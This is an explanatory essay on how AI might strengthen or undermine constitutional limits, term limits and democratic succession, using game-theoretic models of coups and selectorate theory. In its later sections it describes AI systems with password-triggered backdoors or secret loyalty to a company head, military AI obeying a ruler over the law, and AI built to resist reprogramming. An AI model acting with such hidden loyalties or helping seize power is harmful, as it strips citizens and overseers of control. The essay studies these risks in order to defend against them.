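# Would AI Strengthen or Weaken Formal Governance? Legitimacy, Succession and Democratic Stability

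## What makes people obey a constitution

Formal governance is government by published rules that determine who holds an office, for how long, who comes next and who may give orders to whom. People have always had to carry out those rules, as clerks, judges, police officers and soldiers. Artificial intelligence (AI) may take over much of that work, and writers disagree about whether this would strengthen or weaken written rules.

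A president who refuses to leave office illustrates most of the dispute. His last term ends at noon on a date the constitution sets, and another candidate has won the election. After noon he stays in the palace, announces that an emergency obliges him to remain, and orders the police to keep the winner out. AI does most of the work of this country's police and army, such as assigning patrols, flying drones and passing on commands. On one view, this makes the constitution safer than any before it, because AI officials and forces could carry out the rule as written and would stop taking his orders at noon. Others think the constitution is in more danger than ever, because a ruler with such forces no longer needs the many people who could once have refused him.

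To judge between these views, we need to define a few terms and explain why presidents leave office in countries where humans do this work.

A *formal rule* is a written, publicly known procedure that assigns an office or a power, or limits power. One example is the Twenty-second Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. An *informal norm* can also assign or limit power, but it is unwritten, and people follow it because they expect others to follow it and to object when someone does not. The American two-term limit was a norm until 1951. George Washington started it, and Franklin Roosevelt broke it in 1940. *American Civil War Project* describes another norm, an unwritten "balance rule" that reassured slaveholders when written provisions had not been enough. Until 1850, Congress admitted free and slave states in pairs, so that North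 and South had equal numbers in the Senate and each could veto national laws.

*Legitimacy* has two senses. A ruler has descriptive legitimacy when people believe he is entitled to rule, and normative legitimacy when he really is. The two can differ greatly. In July 1944, a group of German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) recounts that both the plotters and their enemies assumed the troops would not follow a revolt while Hitler lived. He had plenty of descriptive legitimacy among those soldiers, but no normative legitimacy on any theory worth holding.

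*Succession* is the passage of an office from one holder to the next. When John F. Kennedy died in 1963, Vice President Lyndon Johnson took the oath within hours, and nobody had to ask whose orders counted. A *coup* is an illegal seizure of executive power by people inside the state, as when the heads of Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973. A *self-coup* is an illegal extension of power by someone who already holds office lawfully. A president who refuses to leave when their term ends is attempting one. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru carried out a self-coup in a day in 1992, when he closed Congress with the army's backing. Others take years. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, cites Venezuela, a democracy for decades, whose leaders removed checks on their power one by one until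 few were left.

### Why a written rule does not enforce itself

A constitution depends on people to enforce it. If the president ignores it, a court can rule against him, but someone has to act on the ruling, and someone else has to deal with the officers who refuse. The state enforces private contracts, but no higher authority enforces a constitution against the state. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) argues that no third party can make a country's ruler keep a promise to hold elections. The people who might enforce the constitution also have their own interests, and Bandeira (2024) models a powerful leader who can bribe or threaten them.

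Democratic constitutions have often been short-lived. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) puts the half-life of those adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years.

People often explain why some constitutions survive by appealing to virtue or a habit of respecting the rules. Fearon points out that liberal theorists since Locke have been unwilling to rely much on the virtue of leaders. The temptations are strong, and in a bitter contest almost any faction can persuade itself that keeping the other side out is right. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, find that scholars in several fields tend to assume either that a government able to punish offenders already exists or that people prefer to comply. Neither assumption explains how a lawful order holds together when it could fall apart.

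The alternative is to look for *self-enforcing* rules, which each powerful party obeys because obeying serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*, in which no party gains by departing from it on its own.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) presents the best-known model of this kind, which treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. The model has one ruler and two groups, A and B. As an illustration, each group starts with 8, and the ruler can transgress against one group by taking 3 from it. Each group then decides whether to resist. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance defeats the ruler only if both groups take part.

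Suppose the ruler moves against B, say by seizing its members' land. The two groups end up as follows.

| | B resists | B stays passive |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 7, B has 5 |
| **A stays passive** | A has 8, B has 4 | A has 8, B has 5 |

Group A has lost nothing, and whatever B does, A ends with 8 if it stays passive and 7 if it resists. A therefore stays passive. B expects this and gives in, because it ends with 5 that way and 4 if it resists alone. The ruler keeps the land. A may detest the seizure and think it plainly unconstitutional, but in a single round that doesn't change its payoffs.

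If the ruler had robbed both groups at once, each would have compared a payoff of 7 from successful joint resistance with 5 from giving in, and they could have kept resisting together as long as each trusted the other to do so. A ruler who understands this therefore targets one group at a time.

Now let the same ruler face the same two groups year after year. Suppose the groups adopt a policy: each helps the other against any transgression, and a group that once fails to help gets no help again. If A helps B, it has 7 this year and 8 in every later year. If A sits this one out, it has 8 this year, but from then on the ruler can rob A without fear, which leaves it with 5 a year. Write δ, a number between 0 and 1, for the weight that A gives to next year's income relative to this year's. Helping pays when

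7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 5δ/(1 − δ),

which comes down to δ ≥ 1/4. A group that cares about next year even a quarter as much as about this one will defend its neighbour. Better still, a ruler who expects the two to stand together has no reason to transgress, so nobody pays the cost of resisting and each group keeps its 8.

This result is fragile because it depends on A believing that its own turn could come. If A is confident that the ruler will only ever prey on B, it has no future loss to fear and is back to comparing 8 with 7. The ruler can strengthen that confidence by giving A a share of what he takes. The bad outcome also remains possible under repetition, because if each group expects the other to stay at home, both will stay at home forever. The model therefore shows only that limits on a ruler can hold.

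To act together, the groups have to agree on what counts as a transgression. Left to themselves they will not, since a tax that looks like robbery to B may look like good policy to A. A written constitution can supply a *focal point*, an outcome that people converge on because each expects the others to. On this account the text has no force of its own. It helps because A and B can both read it, and each knows that the other has. Clear wording therefore matters a great deal. People can dispute every case under "The president shall not govern oppressively", but there is very little to dispute in "the term ends at noon on this date". *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists sufficiently clear and public limits on the ruler among the conditions for a self-enforcing constitution. Hadfield and Weingast derive a similar list (stability, openness, universality, clarity) from a model in which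 ordinary people do the punishing and use the law to decide what to punish.

Rulers know this too, so they seldom announce that they are breaking a rule. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) notes that people reinterpret and revise rules as well as break them. The president in the palace cites an emergency because he wants group A to be unsure whether a limit exists where group B sees one.

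Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories tolerated royal attacks on their Whig rivals until James II turned on the Tories as well. The two parties then united against him, and the settlement that followed listed things a king could not do. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. That exception was large and eventually led to civil war.

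### Elections as a public signal

Weingast assumes that the groups in his model see exactly what the ruler does. Fearon drops that assumption. In his model, a ruler has a fixed sum to divide each period among *n* citizens, where *n* is large, and keeps whatever she does not hand out. Any citizen can protest, at some personal loss. If at least *k* citizens protest, the ruler loses power.

Even when everyone can see how much each person receives, one equilibrium is dictatorship, in which the ruler takes everything and nobody protests because a lone protester would suffer for it and change nothing. When citizens see only their own share, someone who receives little this year cannot tell whether the ruler has robbed the whole country or only her, so she doesn't know whether others are angry enough to join her. Fearon shows that if small protests also go unnoticed, dictatorship is the only equilibrium.

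Elections help citizens coordinate against a ruler who breaks the rules. If the whole country knows that an election is due in November and none is held, every citizen learns of the breach at the same time and knows that everyone else has too. When an election is held, the result combines what millions of people privately know about how the government has treated them. Without elections, citizens would have only rough evidence to go on, and would sometimes have to rebel against a decent ruler to keep the threat of rebellion credible. Elections let them commit in advance to rebel only if a ruler loses and refuses to leave.

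Fearon's account also explains what elections add if fear of revolt can force a ruler to hold them, since the same fear could seemingly force her to govern well directly. Earlier models, including the political scientist Adam Przeworski's account of why parties accept electoral defeat, did not address this puzzle. Fearon argues that fear of revolt constrains a ruler only when elections provide the necessary information. His argument covers elections that a ruler cancels or blatantly rigs, but it is weaker on partial fraud, because a ruler who takes a few points off the opposition's total gives nobody a clear signal.

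The president in the opening case has set off both tripwires by losing the vote count and staying past the date he was due to leave. Whether he falls depends on what people do once they know this, and Weingast and Fearon both look mainly to citizens at large. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* objects that in many states, past and present, constitutional rules have had no effect on the rule of law. It argues instead that rulers are restrained by their dependence on administrators, who limit what rulers can do by choosing whether to implement their policies. The two accounts can both be true, but the payoff table leaves out the administrators who would have to collect the 3.

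### Coups and what soldiers expect of one another

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers want above all to end up on the winning side and to avoid a firefight with their own colleagues. Singh rejects the views that a coup is like a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or like an election, won by the more popular side. He draws on a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Most of those he interviewed in Ghana told him that their political opinions had little to do with the side they took.

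This explains why coup plotters rush to seize radio stations and parliament buildings, which have little tactical value. It also explains why, once on the air, they say little about the justice of their cause and announce that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact". The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who discusses the book in *Power Lies Trembling*, adds that the announcement can work even if nobody believes it. A captain who thinks it is false still has good reason to fall in line if he expects other captains to do so.

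Firepower then matters less than one would expect. Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed men, helped by the government's nervous broadcast appeals not to cooperate with him. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 included nearly all the senior members of the government and had Boris Yeltsin surrounded in the Russian parliament. But Yeltsin kept making speeches, his allies spread word that the coup was collapsing, and the plotters lost confidence in their own troops. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh recalls that King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup in 1981, and credits the broadcast with defeating it.

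Ngo explains the suddenness of such reversals with threshold models, in which each person acts once enough others have acted. In an army of ten units, for example, one might rebel unprompted, another once it sees one unit in revolt, another once it sees two, and so on up to nine. All ten then rebel. But if the unit that needed to see one other in revolt needs to see two instead, the revolt stops at the first unit, although opinion in the army has barely changed. Ngo warns that in such models everyone must choose a side, whereas in a real coup most people try to avoid choosing. Standing aside in this way helps whoever seems to be winning.

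Critics have found gaps in Singh's case. Orbach complains that seven of Singh's eight detailed studies come from Ghana and that the dataset leaves out everything before 1950. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied the centre of the city, and some senior generals leaned their way until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Orbach concludes that ideology and civilian authority can decide a coup. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels seized a major television station and broadcast their announcement, but the president, speaking by video call, and crowds who surrounded the tanks still defeated them. Singh thinks the plotters botched the message by having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement.

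The Japanese case is weaker evidence against Singh than Orbach thinks. Belief in the emperor's right to command gave each officer good reason to expect that the others would obey him. Legitimacy in the descriptive sense is partly a prediction about what other people will do. The Ghanaian coup attempt of 1967, which Beth Rabinowitz raises in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, is harder for Singh to explain because it shows that some people will act on their loyalties without waiting to see who is winning. The plotters controlled the message and had discouraged senior officers from opposing them, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

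Rabinowitz also notes that scholars do not generally count self-coups as coups, but the same logic applies to them. If a president refuses to leave when his term ends, every colonel has to guess which of two presidents the other colonels will obey, and the best evidence any of them has is the election result and the date set by the constitution. Davidson describes American soldiers as being loyal to the Constitution and strongly expecting their colleagues to be loyal to it too.

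### Where AI enters

AI could change who executes orders. In Weingast's model the ruler takes 3 from group B directly, but in a real country he relies on tax collectors, police and soldiers to do it. If AI systems do this work and refuse unlawful orders, the seizure fails even if neither A nor B resists, so citizens have less need to coordinate. If the systems instead have what Davidson calls singular loyalty, and serve one person whatever the law says, they make unlawful seizures easier. Fearon assumes that *k*, the number of protesters who can bring a ruler down, is no larger than the population. That assumption fails if the ruler's forces can hold off a crowd of any size. The country would still hold its election and everybody would know that the president had lost, but the threat of protest could no longer force him to leave.

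A ruler might not need the whole army for this. Davidson suggests that 10% of the systems could be enough if they are secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% do nothing by default in a constitutional crisis. Rawlings won in much the same way, against soldiers who stood aside. So an AI force whose designers instruct it to do nothing when the law is in doubt would not be neutral between the two presidents.

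AI could also change what everyone expects the executors to do. Human armies are hard to predict, and both Rawlings and Yeltsin benefited from that. Human units each have their own threshold for disobeying, but units that run on copies of one AI model may share a single threshold, so that they all turn together or none does. If the public could reliably know in advance that the forces would stop obeying the president at noon, he would have little to gain by staying. If everyone knew that the forces would go on obeying him, few people would risk protesting. And if only a small circle knew how the systems would behave, each side would claim on air that the systems were already on its side, and judges, officers and crowds would have to guess which claim was true before acting.

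## The argument that AI would make formal rules more reliable

The hopeful view, that AI forces would stop obeying the president at noon, when the term ends, depends on five premises. A *charter* here means the written rules, such as a constitution, that AI officials and forces carry out.

1. Formal rules often fail in execution, because the officials who should apply them shirk, take bribes, misread the text or defect together.
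2. Developers can build AI that does what a charter's designers intended, including in cases the designers did not foresee.
3. Developers can copy, test and preserve that disposition.
4. The AI will have enough power to act on the charter against a ruler.
5. The people who write the charter will want to bind rulers.

The fullest defence of the technical premises is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They ask what would be feasible, rather than likely, once there is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, restates their argument and credits them. Shulman also discussed some of the same ideas in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Because these three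 sources share an author or borrow from one another, their agreement adds little to the evidence.

### Four bodies and a term limit

Suppose a term limit holds only if four bodies do their part in turn. The electoral commission must keep the president off the ballot, the constitutional court must reject his appeal, the legislature must swear in the winner, and the army must take its orders from her. If each body does its part 90% of the time, and one body's failure makes another's no more likely, the limit holds with probability

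0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

So four institutions that each look dependable let a president overstay about one time in three. If AI made each institution 99% reliable, the limit would hold 96% of the time. The chance of it holding for ten presidents in a row would be about 67%, compared with 1.5% without AI. Automating only some of the institutions would help less. With three at 99% and the army still at 90%, the limit would hold 87% of the time.

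The calculation assumes that the four bodies fail independently. They might instead fail together, as when a president bribes all four at once, or when all four run on copies of one AI model. A constitution may also use the bodies as backups, so that any one of them alone can stop the president. The table gives the chance that the limit holds in each case.

| | All four must act | Any one is enough |
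|---|---|---|
| **90% each, failing independently** | 66% | 99.99% |
| **90% each, failing together** | 90% | 90% |
| **99% each, failing independently** | 96% | 99.999999% |
| **99% each, failing together** | 99% | 99% |

Shared failures help when all four bodies must act, because the bodies tend to fail at the same time, but they do serious harm when any one body is enough to stop the president. If four human bodies each fail one time in 10, independently of one another, all four fail to stop him once in 10,000 attempts. If four copies of one AI model each fail one time in 100, but always together, they fail to stop him once in 100 attempts. Real institutions are only partly independent, since judges and officers watch one another, but a country that replaced four of them with one model would lose whatever independence they had.

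The calculation also assumes that each body's 90% is fixed. But a president who wants to stay in office will look for the weakest of the four and try to lower its figure. If he gets the army down to 50%, the limit holds less than half the time, even with the other three at 99%.

A deeper problem with blaming execution is that a term limit can fail even when every official does his job. Bolivia's 2009 constitution allowed a president one consecutive re-election. In a 2016 referendum, voters refused to relax the limit for Evo Morales. The next year, the constitutional court set the limit aside on the ground that it violated his political rights, and he ran again in 2019. An electoral commission of perfectly obedient AIs would also have registered him, because the court had cleared him to run. More reliable execution would have preserved the limit only if the AIs had followed the intentions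 of the limit's designers over the court's ruling.

### Asking the founders

MacAskill's version of the AI-enforced constitution would do that. He supposes that one power or alliance dominates the world after AGI and wants to fix some constitution in place. The dominant power or alliance would train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It would give the AGI the means to do so, either by letting it run the country or by designing every military and police system to obey the constitution and refer doubtful cases to the AGI. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident could destroy it. It would also reload the original to check that the systems in daily use, which change as they learn, still kept to their goals.

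MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his short summary of the paper, adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive. He thinks a single country could do the same within its own borders.

Finnveden and colleagues argue for storing a mind as well as a text because writing preserves very little of what its authors thought. Nobody can now find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about a dilemma that a new technology creates, because they did not record enough of their views. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had spent a long time with the charter's designers, going through edge cases and learning what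 each clause was for. For each hard case, officials would start the mind from the same saved state, so that earlier cases could not have changed it, then give it the facts and ask for a ruling.

In the case of the president's emergency, the constitution may say only that he can "take necessary measures" in wartime, and a human judge has to guess whether the drafters meant this to cover staying in office. An AI that had discussed the clause with the drafters would have more evidence of what they meant. The president also couldn't wait for the AI to retire and appoint a friend in its place.

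The weak point is the assumption that the designers had one intention to store. Madison and Hamilton wrote most of *The Federalist*, but they disagreed about the Constitution within six years of the Constitutional Convention. By 1791 they disagreed about whether Congress could charter a national bank, and in 1793 they attacked each other's views in the newspapers over how much power the president had in foreign affairs. Someone building an AI interpreter from that generation's views would have to choose between the two men or blend their positions, and either choice would settle questions that the Convention had left open.

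Finnveden and colleagues would reduce the problem by having the designers discuss disputed cases in advance. For cases that remain unclear, they suggest a central interpreter, whose rulings every part of the system would follow. Without something like this, AI systems could read the same clause differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that unless developers limit this variation, the systems' behaviour may be inconsistent or arbitrary. A central interpreter would make the rulings consistent, but they could still be arbitrary. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it would also be a single point of failure, and suggest using several interpreters that settle their differences before anyone acts on a ruling.

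Reliance on a stored mind could also weaken the charter as a focal point. Citizens can understand "the term ends at noon" without an interpreter. If the limit is instead whatever an AI rules when asked, citizens cannot know it in advance, and a president can claim that the AI ruled in his favor.

Shulman describes adviser models that rival parties could both trust, which might help here. Left and right could each train a model for predictive accuracy alone, then use *interpretability* tools, which read a model's internal workings, to find out what it treats as true. If models from opposed camps kept giving the same answers, bystanders who could not follow the technical details would still have a good sign that the answers were honest, and the shared answer would be a focal point. This suits factual disputes best, such as whether an invasion is under way. It may not settle what a vague clause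 permits, since there may be no fact for the models to converge on.

Shulman also sees a difficulty at the start, when one party may be well ahead in AI. The others could not build a comparable model to check the advice from the leader's model, and the leader might refuse to share that model because its bargaining power depends on it. He suggests that weaker models could cross-examine the stronger one, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it.

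### Copies, drift and backdoors

Human officials retire and die, and their successors may see things differently. If developers build an AI with the right disposition, it need not change in this way. Whether present systems do what their designers intend is a separate, empirical question.

The method is digital error correction, which in its simplest form means storing several copies. If each stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of error, taking the majority of three copies reduces the chance to about three in a million, and five copies reduce it to about one in a hundred million. Better codes can make the chance as small as needed with a fixed proportion of extra storage. Engineers can protect a calculation similarly, by splitting it into parts, running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result. For a calculation of *w* steps, Finnveden and colleagues estimate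 the total work at around *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is huge.

These methods assume that errors affect each copy independently, but a fire could destroy every copy in a building. The institution would therefore also store copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

These measures protect against a machine that stores or runs a program wrongly. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the measures do not prevent changes that come from running the program correctly. An AI that polices a country has to keep learning, and if its goals are entangled with its knowledge, as human values seem to be, new knowledge could change those goals. The concepts in a charter can change too. For example, a clause about "the armed forces" may one day have to cover software that its drafters had no word for.

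Finnveden and colleagues propose several precautions. An institution could often reset its systems to a state it has already tested. It could give several fresh copies the same dispute, with the evidence and arguments in different orders, and compare their rulings. It could also have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. Majority voting would remove random errors, though not errors that all the copies share. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) makes the general point that a constitution enforced by a fallible verifier "inherits that fallibility".

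Telling drift from learning is harder. If an AI that knows more about a dispute rules differently from a fresh copy, it may have drifted, or it may have understood something the fresh copy has not. A ruling that depends on the order in which the AI encountered the arguments is one warning sign of drift. An institution that fears drift enough could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments, and in the extreme could halt philosophical and technological progress. This would risk making its rules too hard to change.

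Finnveden and colleagues call their case about storing information solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift, where they know of no decisive objection but cannot rule out every source of change. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. Much of their doubt matters less for a term limit, because they are considering stability over millions of years. A constitution that AI kept reliable for even a century would be a great improvement on most.

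Sabotage is a more urgent worry because it needs no time to develop. Developers can test an AI in simulated crises, but they cannot simulate everything. An AI might misbehave only on an input that it can recognise but testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Shulman warns that someone could train a model to behave normally until it receives a password, and then to switch sides. In his example, a contractor that supplies AI to the US military uses a code word to make the military work for the contractor, a kind of power Boeing could not gain by sabotaging its aircraft.

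Shulman says that handing over the source code would not rule out a backdoor, since people have managed to hide vulnerabilities even in open-source software. Error correction doesn't help either, because it preserves a backdoor just as well as it preserves the charter. He wants governments to fund research on detecting backdoors or making them harmless. Until that research succeeds, a good test record is weak evidence that an AI has no backdoor if somebody had a motive to insert one.

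An American court has already considered such a fear. In 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. The government argued in part that Anthropic could keep backdoor access to its technology inside national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in August and found that the company had no such access. She also wrote that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, though this does not prove that such models are loyal. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington backed the designation in September, with one judge dissenting.

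### An enforcer stronger than the ruler

Shulman expects AI to acquire the power to enforce a constitution whether or not anyone plans it, because in a world with thousands or millions of robots per person, a state that kept AI out of its security forces would in effect disarm itself. Machines would then replace the soldiers who might have refused to join a coup, so whether the constitution held would depend on what the machines were loyal to.

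Shulman therefore wants developers to build the equivalent of civilian control into the AI itself. The AI should not betray the government to serve the company that made it, or betray the constitutional order to serve the executive officials nominally in charge of it. In a struggle between a president and a congress, it should not help the president overthrow democracy. This resembles law-following AI, which obeys the law rather than a person, but Shulman adds that the AI must also resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. Otherwise, a president whose order it refused could have it reprogrammed to obey.

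Shulman allows that the law may sometimes be unclear. In several Latin American crises, the president and the congress have each claimed to be in the right, the supreme court has taken a side or split, and the army has decided the matter. AI forces would also have to choose which side to support. He proposes that rival parties explore such cases together beforehand, audit the systems jointly and approve the systems' governing principles by a large supermajority.

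Finnveden and colleagues give some idea of how strong the enforcer could be. They estimate that computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expect the price to fall. An institution that dominated the economy could assign an AI to watch each member of the population. But this calculation is about whether outsiders could overthrow an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, whereas a term limit has to constrain the person at the top. The goals that Finnveden and colleagues say an AI could preserve include both democratic decision-making and always doing what some particular group of people would have wanted. Which goal the AI serves depends on who controls the systems when they receive their charter.

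Making the AI resist reprogramming also creates a problem, because somebody must have authority to change the systems when the AI needs repair or the charter needs amending. A president who captures that authority can alter the systems lawfully. If nobody has it, the country cannot correct a mistake. Shulman's supermajority makes capture harder but correction slower, and the AI would still have to judge whether the supermajority was genuine.

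Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that legislatures can delegate work to central banks and courts because they can monitor them and take the power back. An enforcer far more intelligent than the people it governs could reverse that relationship, because it would understand them much better than they understand it. Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. By that standard, a benevolent AI guardian of the constitution could still dominate the citizens.

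Part of this objection depends on superintelligence, which the argument does not need. Finnveden and colleagues think roughly human-level AI would be enough, and human judges could follow its reasoning more easily. But citizens who understood exactly why the AI was wrong might still lack the numbers or weapons to stop it.

### Who would agree to such a charter

Rivals could design an AI together to be the outside enforcer that constitutions lack in Fearon's account. They might want one because a party that expects to be out of power half the time would gain a lot from an enforcer that neither side could dismiss. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that groups with very different values could build AI around a compromise and give it the military means to enforce that compromise. MacAskill extends the idea to treaties between countries that can each verify that the other's military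 and police AI will obey the terms.

That reasoning works for parties that need each other's agreement, but a government that already controls the systems may not need anyone's. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* traces the Anthropic dispute to the company's terms, which barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that it would not let private vendors decide how the technology is used. The Pentagon was demanding freedom within the law, and one can reasonably hold that a company should not set limits for an elected government. But the dispute shows that an executive may resist limits that anyone else builds into its tools.

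Anthropic has published something like a charter, a constitution that directs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the constitution covers the company's general-access models but not those it supplies to the military. The limits in the Pentagon dispute came from a contract. Abiri argues that such decisions belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics.

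The choice of authors also affects the text. Abiri describes a 2023 experiment in which a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI constitution. Their version overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The experiment did not examine whether the public would bind rulers more tightly than a company or a government would, so it does not test the premise about motives.

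Someone also has to look after the charter once it exists. *Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes a participatory process for writing AI constitutions, raises the questions of who should have custody of one and who may put changes into effect. Shulman prefers a body on which rivals sit together, such as the US Federal Election Commission, which has members from both parties. He would add fast judicial review and perhaps more frequent elections, in case AI compresses decades of change into one term of office. He concedes that such reforms would take a lot of foresight and meet great inertia. MacAskill would spread control across countries. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview with him, he thinks any single democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian, but the members of a coalition are unlikely to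 all do so.

Each of these proposals is easier to adopt before anyone commands an AI army. Until then, no party knows which party will be in office when one exists, and each has reason to fear what the others would do with it. A president who already has the army can refuse the charter, or write one that tells the systems to obey him and have engineers copy, test and preserve that version.

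## The argument that AI would concentrate power

The opposite argument, that AI would concentrate power, centers on a president who already commands an AI army and so can write his own charter. Its fullest statement is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The argument has four premises.

1. A ruler needs many people to carry out his orders and keep him in office.
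2. Because he needs them, he has to reward them, and there are things he cannot make them do.
3. AI can replace those people.
4. Whoever directs the AI is then free of the limits those people imposed.

If all four hold, a constitution could lose its force without anyone changing a word of it.

### The people a ruler has to keep

In 207 BC Zhao Gao, the chancellor of the Qin empire, was planning a revolt. He was already very powerful, but he feared that the court would not obey him, so he tested the officials by bringing a deer before the emperor and calling it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. He later had those who had said "deer" prosecuted. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) retells the story from the ancient historian Sima Qian.

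Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed, describes this dependence precisely. The *selectorate* is everyone with a say in who rules. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In an honest two-candidate election, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is about half of those who vote. Under a military junta, the selectorate might be the officer corps and the winning coalition might be a dozen generals. A ruler loses power when a rival offers enough of the coalition a better deal.

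A ruler with a large coalition has a selfish reason to govern for the public. Suppose he has $100 million a year to spend on keeping his supporters. If he needs 1,000 officers, he can give each $100,000. If he needs 10 million voters, he can give each only $10, and he will please them more by building roads and clinics they can all use.

A simplified version of the theory also shows how much he has to give away. Let *R* be his yearly revenue, *W* the number of people in his coalition, *S* the number in the selectorate, and *z* what he pays each supporter a year. A rival can promise his helpers everything in the first year, which is *R*/*W* each. After that, he will choose a permanent coalition from the whole selectorate and pay its members *z*, so each helper has only a *W*/*S* chance of a place. With δ again as the weight on next year's income, a supporter stays loyal if

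z/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + (W/S) × δz/(1 − δ).

The ruler's total bill, *Wz*, must therefore be at least

R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S).

When δ is 0.9, a ruler who needs the support of 90% of the selectorate has to hand over 53% of his revenue. The share falls to 18% if he needs half of the selectorate, and to about 10% if he needs 1%. It never falls below 10%, however small the coalition, because a rival can always offer all the revenue to the few people whose support is needed. To keep that last 10%, the ruler needs supporters whom no rival can win over with a better offer. AI that obeyed him whatever anyone offered would meet that condition, so it would let him keep more revenue than a smaller circle of generals could.

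Rulers depend on other people for more than money. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and a ruler still needs the rest of society to cooperate after taking power. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a government lacks. Forethought adds that AI could also make strikes ineffective, and that a new ruler could later replace the allies who had helped him.

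The argument about AI assumes only that a ruler who needs people's support can do less than one who doesn't. It does not depend on how well the size of a ruler's coalition predicts what governments do, which political scientists dispute.

### Who would direct the AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, a level far beyond the systems of April 2025. They describe three ways such AI could free a small group from needing anyone else.

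The danger of *singular loyalty*, where AI systems openly serve one person or office-holder, comes mainly from heads of state and senior officers. A head of state is often the formal commander of the army, which provides a reason that sounds legitimate for demanding that its machines obey him. In one scenario in Forethought's report, designers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order even though nobody had tampered with them. A government that feared a rival country could rush such robots into service before anyone had settled whether the law or the head of state takes priority.

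Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow the president to have robots like these. He thinks this would go against the clear intention of the Constitution, but the document has no clause about a robot army. A president taking this route could act openly. The president would need lawmakers, judges and procurement officials to let the army buy the systems, but would no longer need soldiers to agree to each order.

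The danger of *secret loyalty* comes mainly from the heads of AI companies, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also attempt it. A chief executive has no legal claim to command the army, so any systems that served him would have to appear to serve someone else. At present, it would be hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. Forethought worries that AI will take over the work of developing AI, leaving few people in a position to detect it.

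Davidson sees serious obstacles to this route. Years later, somebody might invent a better test, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the scheme. An automated army would also contain hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and one company might find it very hard to keep hidden control of them all.

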